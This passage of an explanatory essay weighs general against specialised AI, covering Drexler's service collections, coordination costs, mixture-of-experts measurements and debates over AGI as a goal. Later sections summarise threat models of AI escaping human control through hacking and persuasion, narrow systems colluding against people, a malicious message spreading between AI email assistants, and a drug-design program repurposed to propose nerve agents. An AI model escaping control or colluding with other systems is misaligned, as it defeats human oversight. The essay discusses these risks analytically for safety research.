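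If this reply is right, AI can, at least in principle, overcome the obstacle of unwritten know-how, though basic robotics tasks are a long way from running a car plant. General ability might be enough for a system to learn how to make cars, but only if it also had a factory to experiment in, materials to waste, permission to operate and time to learn.

### Which problems are limited by thought?

Suppose an anonymous note gives the correct answer to a problem, but no proof that it is correct. If little work remains, the main obstacle was finding the answer, but if years of work remain, there are other obstacles.

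The note isn't a complete test, because some answers are easy to check but impossible to work out. A diver could check a shipwreck's coordinates in a day, but if no surviving record gives a clue to its position, thinking won't find it and somebody has to search the seabed. So we also have to ask whether the existing evidence is enough to work out the answer.

| Problem | Is the existing evidence enough? | What remains after the note arrives |
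|---|---|---|
| Breaking HAWK-256 | Yes | A few hours of computing |
| Improving the attack on seven-round AES | Yes | Weeks of checking by people |
| Finding a flaw in open-source software | Usually | Confirming it, then writing, releasing and installing a fix |
| Finding a lost ship with no useful records | No | One dive |
| Treating lung scarring | Only enough to suggest drugs | Years of trials, then approval and production |
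| Preventing measles | Yes, the answer is known | Vaccinating children everywhere |

More intelligence helps most with the first two. It helps least with measles, which has had an effective vaccine since 1963. The World Health Organization estimated that measles still killed about 107,500 people in 2023, mostly young children who hadn't had all their doses.

A problem can change category if its solutions become faster to check. If Claude had also written a computer-checkable proof of its AES attack, the researchers might have checked it in days instead of weeks. A reliable early sign that a drug was working would shorten trials. Reasoning might help to find one, but doctors would first have to confirm that it predicted how patients did later.

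These limits also apply to specialised systems. A program that only designs drugs has to wait for the same trials as a general model. If anything, breadth is more useful in the later stages, because a system that can also write software, plan a trial and operate laboratory equipment can do more of the work that remains once somebody has the right idea.

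## Could a collection of specialised systems replace a general one?

A company could use different specialised systems to write software, plan a trial and operate laboratory equipment, much as it now employs different people for these jobs. If the collection could also add a specialised system whenever a new kind of job came up, it might provide general abilities without anyone having to build a general system.

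K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, set out the fullest version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called it Comprehensive AI Services. Many of his reasons were about safety, but he also thought it a more natural way to get general abilities than building one system that has them all.

A service, as defined on the Alignment Forum, "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Translating a document is an example, since the job ends when the translation is finished.

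Each of Drexler's services performs a narrow range of tasks but may draw on broad knowledge. Some knowledge of chemistry helps a system translate a chemistry textbook, and Drexler thought that deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering could improve translation too. A large language model that a company uses only for translation would therefore count as a translation service, although its training data is general.

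### How the collection would handle a new task

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks are close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor, and broader services are larger tiles. Suppose a farmers' association wants to diagnose diseases of cassava plants from photographs, and no existing service does this. The collection might proceed as follows:

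1. One service interprets the request, asks about anything unclear and turns the description into a list of numbers that gives the task's position in the space.
2. Another service searches for the closest matches. This is fast even in a huge collection. By 2017 an algorithm could find 100 close matches among more than 10 million items in milliseconds.
3. The closest match diagnoses tomato plants. A development service fine-tunes it on photographs of cassava.
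4. If the result isn't good enough, a slower and more expensive development service tries out different designs and training methods.
5. If that fails too, research services look for a new approach and divide the work among narrower services.
6. Other services test the finished system, monitor it in use and improve it with feedback from the farmers.

The cassava service then becomes part of the collection, so the next request of this kind takes little work. Drexler argues that a collection able to keep extending itself in this way is a form of general intelligence.

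This argument depends mainly on the development and research services, because without them the collection could do only what its members already do. To handle a new problem, these services would have to build a system for something nobody has tried before, which seems to require very broad abilities. Drexler replies that they too would delegate to narrower services, as people in a research laboratory do. But the AI systems that now come closest to doing such work are general language models.

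### Tasks that are hard to divide

In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) objected that many complex tasks don't split easily into parts. To write that essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

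Drexler's best counterexample is the modern company, which can do things far beyond the abilities of any one employee. A chemical company employs organic chemists and financial managers who need to know little about each other's daily work.

Both examples are sound, but they differ in how much the parts of the task depend on each other. A chemist can give the finance department a list of costs, but Ngo couldn't have conveyed his impression of Drexler's report to another writer as a list of facts. The proof that settled the unit distance problem is more like Ngo's essay, because it connected two distant branches of mathematics, and two specialists could have found it together only if they had known what to ask each other.

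Ngo accepted that a general system might consist of many parts. He objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does. A system that learns its own way of dividing the work would probably do better, because people don't know the best way to divide it.

### The cost of coordination

If ten specialists must all consult one another, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 links between them. A hundred specialists have 4,950 links, or 110 times as many.

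Adam Smith, writing in the eighteenth century, thought the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit. In their model:

net output per person = B(H, n) − C(n)

Here n is the number of specialists on a team and H is their general knowledge. B is what each person produces before coordination costs, and it rises with n because people get better at a task when they have fewer other tasks to do. C is the coordination cost per person, which also rises with n. The team is at its best size when the gain from adding another specialist no longer exceeds the extra cost.

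Suppose B is 10√n, and each person loses one unit to communicating with each colleague, so that C is n − 1. Somebody working alone produces 10 units. In a team of 25, each person produces 50 − 24 = 26 units, the highest possible. In a team of 100, each produces 100 − 99 = 1 unit. Halving the loss per colleague quadruples the best team size to 100 people, who produce 50.5 units each.

A hundred specialists need 4,950 links if each deals directly with every other, but only 100 if they all deal with a single coordinator. The coordinator must know enough about every field to send work to the right place. Becker and Murphy give the example of paediatricians, most of whom don't specialise in one childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they might have to visit several paediatricians if all of them were highly specialised. Doctors do specialise in diseases that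 take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat, such as childhood cancers.

Ngo similarly argues that combining specialised AI services to do something new requires a broad understanding of the world, even if each service is excellent. This is a strong objection to the idea that a collection of specialised systems can do without generality, but it leaves open how skilled the system coordinating them must be in each field. A coordinator that scores 15 out of 100 on every task, working with specialists that score 90 on one task each, might solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

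Drexler has come to a similar view. His June 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes generality as a specialised role, in which large models interpret the request, track the context and direct smaller models. He adds that choosing what to ask matters more for a coordinator than having the answers.

Coordination may also be easier for machines than for people. Much of the difficulty in Becker and Murphy's model comes from conflicts of interest, as when members of a large team work less hard because each gets only a small share of the reward. Software doesn't work for wages, so it avoids this kind of conflict, but it can still misinterpret a request or pass on a mistake.

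OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. There were almost 50 million possible pairs of agents, but they exchanged only 2.7 million messages. If each message had one recipient, at least 94% of the pairs never communicated directly. The agents all ran on one model, so they could divide the work without being different specialised systems.

### Szabo's argument from the market

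Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, went further than Drexler, arguing that even if a general intelligence existed, specialised machines would easily beat it in the marketplace. At the start of the twentieth century, mental arithmetic was one of the main signs of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of additions for each one a person does, and nobody expects a machine that adds to do anything else.

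Szabo also drew evidence from economics, where the benefits of specialisation are well established, and from comparisons of specialised and general algorithms. In those comparisons, he saw the same trade-off between generality and power that Newell had described.

A critic asked Szabo why general human intelligence exists if specialisation is so beneficial. The critic argued that, in that case, animals with more specialised intelligence should already have filled every niche that humans now occupy. The critic's own explanation was that specialised algorithms are more efficient but hard for people or evolution to invent, so a general method is useful for problems that do not yet have a specialised one.

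This answer is good and compatible with most of Szabo's evidence. Specialised machines may win every established market while a general intelligence is still needed to find new markets and build the specialised machines. The human specialists in Szabo's economic evidence also began as children who could have learned many other trades.

### One broad model or thousands of narrow ones

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that he overlooked how much cheaper it is to train one broad model and adapt it. In its hypothetical example, a company can either spend $1 trillion training a separate system for each task, or spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. Both approaches cost $1 trillion for one task, but for a hundred tasks, separate systems cost $100 trillion and a shared model costs about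 $1.1 trillion.

The figures are invented to make the saving large, and the real saving depends on how much the tasks have in common. But the experiments on scarce data support the basic argument. Toyota's robots, for example, needed far fewer examples of a new task after broad training. Ngo had expected something similar in 2019, because people use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, a single system is probably more efficient than separate ones.

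Drexler accepted much of this in a later update to *Reframing Superintelligence*. He had imagined a separate system for each service, whereas one language model can translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general system would be more complicated than a collection of specialised ones. He also concluded that "Generality facilitates specialization", which fits his own proposal.

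Becker and Murphy reached a similar conclusion about people. In their model, general knowledge makes it easier to learn a particular skill, so larger and more specialised teams become worthwhile as general knowledge grows. They report that probably no more than 15% of doctors in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75% of American doctors in recent years.

A company may still prefer a specialised system once training is over. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, general models cost more to run, so it makes sense to fine-tune one and then shrink it as far as the task allows. Translation might need only a small model, while running a company might benefit from one that is as general as possible.

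In 2025 Drexler offered a new argument for many small models. A model with ten times the parameters also needs ten times the training tokens, so it costs about 100 times as much to train. For the price of one model with 500 billion parameters, a company could train 10,000 models with 5 billion each. Together they would have 50 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as the large one. Even if every small model used 60% of its capacity for the same basic knowledge, the remaining 20 trillion parameters would be 40 times as many as the large model has.

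The data is a bigger problem. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 10 trillion tokens for the large model and 100 billion for each small one. If every small model had its own material, the 10,000 models would need 1,000 trillion tokens in total. Bloomberg had enough financial text for such a model, collected over forty years, but few other fields have anything similar. The small models could share general text, but then each would have to learn grammar and arithmetic separately. Drexler notes that fine-tuning avoids some of the drawbacks of specialisation, but fine-tuning starts with a more general model.

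### Specialists inside one model

A mixture-of-experts model puts the division of labour inside a single system. At many points in the model, a small component called a router scores a set of networks, known as experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores:

output = Σ g(i) × E(i), summed over the chosen experts

E(i) is the result from expert i, and g(i) is the weight that the router gives it. If the router chooses two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 70% of one result plus 30% of the other. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, chooses 8 of 256 experts at a time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so it needs far less computation than an ordinary model of the same size.

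Drexler describes a 2017 translation system with thousands of expert components. During training, they came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning without anyone telling them what to specialise in. He saw this as evidence that even a task that seems indivisible can be divided. The example also supports Ngo's view that a system may find a better division than people would.

*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model uses different experts for different subjects. For each pair of subjects, it compared how often the model used each expert, with the similarity measure that Hill's team used for researchers' citations. A subject's isolation is 1 minus its average similarity to the other subjects. It is 0 if the model uses the same experts in the same proportions for all subjects, and 1 if the subject shares no experts with the others.

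| Subject | Qwen3-235B | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Law | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Science | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Questions from many subjects | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The experts in Qwen models are partly divided by subject, while those in DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 overlap much more. No model came close to having a separate set of experts for each field, and the highest isolation among the five models tested was 0.64. This is evidence against thinking of these models as collections of separate systems for fields such as medicine and law. The experts also can't work alone, since they train together and depend on the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which removing a few especially important experts made a whole model fail.

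They also report results for two versions of a smaller Qwen model, one of which reasons at length before answering. Isolation was lower in the reasoning version for seven of the nine sets of questions. This may be because reasoning draws on skills that many subjects share, or because it contains similar phrases whatever the subject, and the same experts handle those phrases.

Knowing which experts a model uses for a subject can reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report that concentrating further training on the most specialised experts improved performance in particular fields by 66% to 94% with only 15% of the original training resources. But they warn that specialised experts don't guarantee a good model.

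### General models with specialised helpers

Drexler wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that AI systems with several components have become dominant. Many of these have a general model at the centre. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he gives the example of Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model can use 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Claude followed the same pattern when it worked with protein-design programs, as did GPT-6.2 when it left the choice of amino acids to a specialised model.

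*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) proposes putting a router in charge instead. It would keep a record of what many models are good at and send each request to the most suitable one, whether large or small, general or specialised. This selection is much like the search for the nearest tile in Drexler's proposal.

In 2025, Hongjin Su and others at Nvidia and elsewhere trained a small coordinator, a model with 8 billion parameters, to decide when to search the web, run a program or consult another model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, it scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was about 2.5 times as efficient.

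This is good evidence that a coordinator doesn't need to be the most capable member of a team, but it isn't evidence that specialised systems can replace general ones, because the models this coordinator could consult included GPT-5, which is itself a general system.

Small models can also do the routine work. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) showed why companies often organise people this way. If it is hard to work out who can solve each problem, ordinary workers should learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to specialists.

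Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per request and a large one costs 20 cents. Out of 100 requests, the small model can handle 80 and passes on the other 20. The total cost is $1 + $4 = $5, compared with $20 for sending everything to the large model. If the small model misses half of the hard requests, it passes on only ten. The cost falls to $3, but ten customers get bad answers. The saving is worthwhile only if the small model can identify the requests it can't handle, which even large models often fail to do.

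Peter Belcak and others, also at Nvidia, estimated in 2025 that small models could handle about 40% to 70% of the requests that three open-source agents sent to large models. They based this on the kinds of work involved, such as filling in templates, and didn't measure how well the agents would perform with small models. These AI systems usually send exceptions to larger general models, whereas Garicano's companies send them to specialists.

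### Is the collection itself general?

A collection can be general even if none of its members is, just as a company can build an airliner that no employee could design alone. If being general means doing many tasks now, a large enough set of services qualifies, as would Kilov's archipelago of experts. This is a low standard, since the office computer with its hundred programs also met it.

If being general means being able to learn new tasks, the collection needs services that develop other services. A finished translation service may never learn anything new, so we have to judge the whole collection, including its development services. Ngo points out that if any part that does useful computation can count as a service, so can each lobe of the human brain. The brain would still be one general intelligence, so dividing a system into parts doesn't by itself make it less general.

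Chollet's definition is harder to meet because it depends on how efficiently a system learns. If the cassava service needs 10,000 labelled photographs, and a general model can do equally well after reading a page of instructions and seeing five examples, the general model has learned more efficiently. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler expects the time needed to create and add a specialised model to fall from months to hours where performance is easy to measure and the risks are low. A few hours of training would hardly matter for a task that thousands of people will repeat every day, but if somebody needs to do a task only once, it would be better to use the most general model in the collection.

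## Should AI research aim at general or specialised systems?

A general model is convenient for a one-off job if somebody has already built one. That doesn't settle whether researchers should put most of their effort into building such models, which few did twenty years ago.

### How generality became a goal

After the market for expert systems collapsed around 1990, most AI researchers worked on narrow problems such as recognising speech or filtering spam, where they could measure their progress. In the early 2000s a small group complained that the field had given up on its original aim. When one of them, Ben Goertzel, needed a title for a book he was editing on the subject, Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book came out in 2007, and the group held its first AGI conference a year later.

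The push for AGI began as a protest by a few outsiders and later became the business plan of some of the world's richest companies. In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Its mission was "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". OpenAI followed in 2015. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) counts Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies founded to build AGI, and says Meta and Microsoft later took a similar path.

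### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues think a goal for AI should be achievable, be described accurately and let researchers measure progress. They think each of the popular definitions of AGI fails at least one of these tests. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of learning useful tasks that people can't do at all. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

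They present this as a case for specialisation, but it covers more tasks than most definitions of AGI do, because it includes the whole human range plus useful tasks beyond it. They reject the idea of a finished system that does everything at once. Their ideal system would still be extremely general in its ability to learn, and they accept that their definition is close to Chollet's. They object mainly that he calls it general and uses human intelligence as the benchmark.

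The difference between being able to do every job and being able to learn any job still matters to engineers. Suppose a system has room for 1,000 rules and every job takes 900. One copy can't do two jobs, but a company could run a hundred copies and teach each a different job. The system would fail a test that requires one copy to do every job, but pass a test of whether a new copy can learn whatever job comes next.

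Learning speed is hard to measure. One system may learn a task in ten hours from five examples, while another needs 10,000 examples but finishes in an hour. A chess engine would seem to learn chess instantly because it can already play. Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for built-in knowledge and experience, but a measure of speed alone ignores both. Nobody can test every task, so the result also depends on which tasks the tester picks. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful enough to include.

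Rewarding fast learning would probably lead developers back to broad training, since broad training helped the Toyota robots learn new tasks from fewer examples. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that specialising in many tasks requires generic knowledge. They recommend acquiring this knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. Language models learn this way too, but Goldfeder's group prefers systems that predict how a situation will develop, rather than the next word, and use those predictions to plan.

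Part of their case against language models is a calculation by LeCun. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is:

(1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, the formula gives a 100-token answer a 37% chance of being right and a 1,000-token answer a chance of about 1 in 23,000. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. OpenAI's o3 learned to catch errors in its own programs, and the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for about four days before they had a proof. Goldfeder and colleagues' better argument for trying other designs is that when nearly everyone builds the same kind of model, nobody finds out whether another kind would work better.

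### Many goals instead of one

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, doubt that the field needs a single guiding goal. They describe six problems that talk of AGI makes worse. People believe they agree on a goal when they don't. Vague goals lead to experiments that can't prove a claim wrong. People treat decisions about what AI is for as purely technical. Luck and financial incentives favour some goals over better ones. Developers use their systems' flexibility as an excuse to put off important decisions. Most communities and academic disciplines have no say.

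They call the fifth problem "generality debt", after technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts. A company that sells a program for reading chest X-rays has to state which conditions it detects and how often it is wrong. If the company sells a general-purpose model instead, it can skip this, and every hospital that wants to use the model must either run its own tests or accept the risk of not testing.

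El-Mhamdi and colleagues' clearest example of hidden disagreement is OpenAI. Its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but press reports in December 2024 said it had agreed with Microsoft that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that by such a financial standard, Google's advertising software would probably be more general than any language model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, notes that iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars but are not AGI.

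Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend stating goals precisely, pursuing many of them and letting more people help choose them. They would spread computing power across different approaches instead of devoting most of it to AGI. As a warning, they cite the decades when researchers neglected neural networks while industry committed fully to expert systems. But the neglected approach was the more general one, so the episode supports pursuing a variety of goals without showing that specialised ones are better.

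Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think researchers can fix the goal of AGI by defining it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels. They think people like AGI because it offers one big vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many precise goals, and that the term carries too much hype for a better definition to help. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest benefiting human beings. That goal is even vaguer than AGI, although they say there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs.

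A vague goal may do less harm than critics fear, because specific results can still be checked. Medicine aims at health, which is hard to define, but a trial of a blood-pressure drug measures blood pressure. Similarly, OpenAI pursues AGI, but mathematicians can check its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without defining AGI.

### Tools for particular problems

Marcus wants the industry to "concentrate on narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems", and gives examples from Google DeepMind and Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis. He isn't against AGI, which he thinks could change the world, and he put his name to the 2025 definition that compares AI with a well-educated adult. But he argues that AGI is the wrong goal for now, because language models make too many mistakes and haven't brought the profits the industry predicted.

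One of Marcus's main figures comes from an MIT project, which reported that 95% of companies that had tried out AI got little or no return. But the same study found that about 40% of organisations had successfully introduced general chatbots, compared with 5% for task-specific tools. The 95% figure is therefore poor evidence for building narrower products. The comparison doesn't count against systems like AlphaFold, though, because chatbots are easier to introduce and the task-specific tools also used generative AI. Marcus was also writing in October 2025, before general models began to settle famous open problems in mathematics.

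The next month, Microsoft announced a similar plan, which Fortune (2025) described as a deliberate contrast with the goals of OpenAI and Meta. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), by then the head of Microsoft AI, rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He promised systems that would mostly specialise in particular fields and would therefore be easier to control.

Suleyman's main example was MAI-DxO, a medical system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors who were not allowed to use colleagues, textbooks or search engines solved about 20%. More importantly, MAI-DxO's medical knowledge came from a general model. The system has a language model play a panel of doctors, and it got its best result with OpenAI's o3. Another of his examples, an AI companion that would help everyone to learn, work and cope with everyday life, is very broad.

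### Four arguments for specialised machines

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if outsiders can ask it for only a few services, however complicated it is inside. They see little reason not to specialise machines, since only human workers suffer from boredom and loss of purpose. They also offer four arguments for specialisation.

General models raise a security concern because they learn from huge, varied data, much of it from the open web, which makes malicious material harder to spot. Having many parameters makes this worse. Suppose an honest record consists of independent measurements, each of which typically differs from the average by 1. A record with four measurements is then about √4 = 2 away from the average record, and one with a million measurements is about 1,000 away. An attacker could make one of the million measurements wrong by 1,000, leave the rest at the average,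 and get past any filter that checks only the overall distance.

This is really an argument against large systems and mixed data. A specialised system with a trillion parameters would have a similar weakness, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition allows such systems.

The engineering argument for specialised systems is stronger. Programmers divide big systems into modules that each do one thing, so that they can test, repair and replace each one separately. They can also give each module only the access it needs. A program that reads X-rays doesn't need the internet, and withholding access limits the damage if an attacker takes control of the program. In 2024, researchers showed that a malicious message could spread from one AI email assistant to another because the assistants could both read and send mail. But this is a reason to limit what a system can do, which doesn't require limiting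 what it knows. A hospital can give a general model access to the X-rays and nothing else.

The economic argument uses David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, according to which a worse worker can still be useful to a better one. Suppose a general model can answer 10 legal questions or translate 10 documents in an hour, while a small translation system can translate 5. If a firm needs 5 translations, the general model alone can do them in half an hour and answer 5 legal questions in the other half. If the small system does the translations, the general model can answer 10 legal questions in the same hour.

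With machines, however, the firm could buy a second copy of the general model. Two copies could translate the 5 documents and answer 15 legal questions. The small system is the better purchase only if it is much cheaper to run, as specialised systems often are.

The last argument comes from sociology. Members of a profession form bodies that set standards and share good practice, and the World Wide Web Consortium does the same for companies that build on the web. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast this with the company towns of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, where the main employer also owned most of the houses and shops. These companies did too many jobs to do them all well, and they had great power over residents. A company whose AI handled everybody's work, shopping and medical questions might have similar power. But a company could also gain such power by owning a thousand narrow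 systems, and competition between several general models would reduce the danger.

Above all, El-Mhamdi and colleagues want people to be able to specify exactly what a system should do and then check that the system does it. This is easy for a program that sorts a list, because the result must contain the same items in the right order. They admit that nobody can do it for tasks like translation or moderating hate speech, where a complete specification would be enormous or people would never agree on one. The European Union's AI Act is 144 pages long and still far from precise enough for a computer to apply. Making a system narrow therefore isn't enough to make it checkable, because translation is no easier to specify for a translation program than for a general model.

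### Are narrow systems safer?

In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to stop anyone from building a system with all three. He would allow AlphaGo, which was highly capable but narrow, and a small language model, which is broad but neither very capable nor very autonomous. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he calls such systems Tool AI and argues that they could provide almost everything people want from AGI, with scientists still doing the science but using better tools. He concedes that it would take longer to cure every disease, which he calls "a real cost."

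*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains how narrowness could make even a superhuman system safe. An AI would need skills such as hacking and persuasion to escape human control. A system that excels at designing drugs but has learned neither skill couldn't escape by itself. The paper suggests that a safe general model could write the training data for such systems and leave out the dangerous subjects. However, if narrow systems had goals of their own, two with complementary skills might work together against people.

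Bengio's group thinks an AI could take control only if it had intelligence, ways of acting on the world and goals to pursue, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Narrow training limits a system's intelligence. The group doesn't regard breadth as the main danger, and its own proposal, Scientist AI, keeps the broad knowledge but removes the goals. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true without pursuing any outcome.

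*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, describes a mathematical argument that such a system would be very unlikely to develop hidden goals. The argument depends on several assumptions that nobody has yet fully tested. It also does not cover misuse of the system or agents built on top of it.

Narrow systems can do great harm without escaping anyone's control. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and others reported that they had made a drug-design program search for toxic molecules, which it normally avoided. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted to be even deadlier. A program for designing viruses could be more dangerous still, because viruses spread. A more general system would add to the risk, since making a weapon takes many skills besides designing it. Keep The Future Human also warns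 that Tool AI could be used for scams, put people out of work and produce addictive content tailored to each person.

Competition is a more practical objection. Suppose two companies each earn $5 billion a year from narrow tools. If only one of them builds a general agent, it earns $8 billion and its rival earns $1 billion. If both do, each earns $3 billion, because they compete for the same customers and pay for more accidents. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by building the agent, so both build one and their earnings fall from $5 billion to $3 billion each.

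Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can solve this kind of problem, and Suleyman calls for companies and governments to work together. Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing power that AI systems use. He thinks governments could enforce them because only a few companies make the specialised chips. He would also make developers strictly liable for any harm from systems that combine all three properties he describes.

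*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for a 2022 essay prize, predicted that companies would lose interest in AGI even without such rules, but they have not. It also predicted that 1,000 narrow networks would beat one general system with the same data and computing power, though nobody has run that exact contest. The essay reassured readers that a network that stops learning once it is in use can't carry out a long plan, because it has no record of which steps it has completed. Developers have since got around this by letting agents keep written notes.

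### The case for generality

The saving from adapting one general model, instead of building many separate systems, depends on the number of uses. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to build and $100,000 to adapt to each use, while a specialised system costs $5 million per use. The general model becomes cheaper at 205 uses, and for 1,000 uses it saves $3.9 billion. If the general model costs one cent more per request to run, the extra running costs will cancel that saving after 390 billion requests.

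This calculation leaves out the people who would otherwise get nothing. A small museum that wants to catalogue 3,000 letters in an old dialect will never pay $5 million for a system to read them, but it might pay $50 to use a general model. There could be millions of jobs like this, each too small to justify its own system, and the general model's developer doesn't need to know they exist.

The developer of a general system doesn't need to foresee every problem it will be used for. A specialised system can handle a new case of a familiar problem. In March 2020, for example, DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for several proteins of the new coronavirus. But the pandemic also raised urgent questions about ventilators, school closures and vaccine rumours, and nobody had built systems for those. Building one for each would have taken time, and much of the data didn't exist yet. A capable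 general model could have started helping with all of them on the first day.

Despite their fears, Bengio and colleagues give a scientific reason why the most advanced systems are general. Learning about many fields lets a system reason by analogy between them. The unit distance proof connected areas of mathematics in this way.

General models can also help with research, including research on specialised systems. Suppose a general model can collect data, write programs and run tests well enough to cut the cost of a specialised system from $5 million to $50,000. That is less than the $100,000 it took to adapt the general model, so specialised systems become the cheaper choice even for fairly rare tasks. Anyone who wants thousands of excellent specialised tools would then have good reason to want a general model first.

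This is perhaps the best argument for generality, but it depends on AI systems being able to design their own successors, an ability that particularly worries Bengio and colleagues. If systems began to do this, as I. J. Good expected, people might have little time to check whether each new one was safe.

### Facts, values and who decides

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers can measure whether broad training makes a model better at chemistry and how much a specialised system costs to build. LawZero has also proposed ways to test the assumptions behind its safety argument.

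Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Aguirre argues that people should wait, because they can always build AGI later but might not survive building it too soon. Waiting also does irreversible harm, since some people will die of diseases that AGI might have cured. Suppose a ten-year delay causes 5 million extra deaths a year and reduces the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, the delay causes 50 million deaths and prevents an average of 80 million. If it reduces the chance by only half a point, it prevents an average of 40 million and is no longer worthwhile on these terms.

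The size of the reduction is a factual question, although nobody knows how to measure it. Deciding whether to count future generations as well requires a value judgement, which could matter far more than whether the reduction is one point or half a point.

A third disagreement is about who should make these choices. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to learn useful tasks, but somebody has to decide what is useful. At present, the companies that build AI mostly decide. Suleyman asked who gets to judge whether developers are serving humanity, but he did so while announcing what Microsoft had already chosen to build. Aguirre wants the public to decide through their governments. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to involve users, experts from other fields and the people whom AI affects.

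El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a small example of how the people affected by a system can help shape it. The WeBuildAI project developed software that decided which organisations should receive donated food. The donors, the recipients, the volunteers and the charity in charge all had a say in how it made those decisions. The narrow task helped, because the organisers could list the groups it affected. Nobody could make such a list for a model that answers questions about anything, so giving everyone a say would require something closer to a national election.
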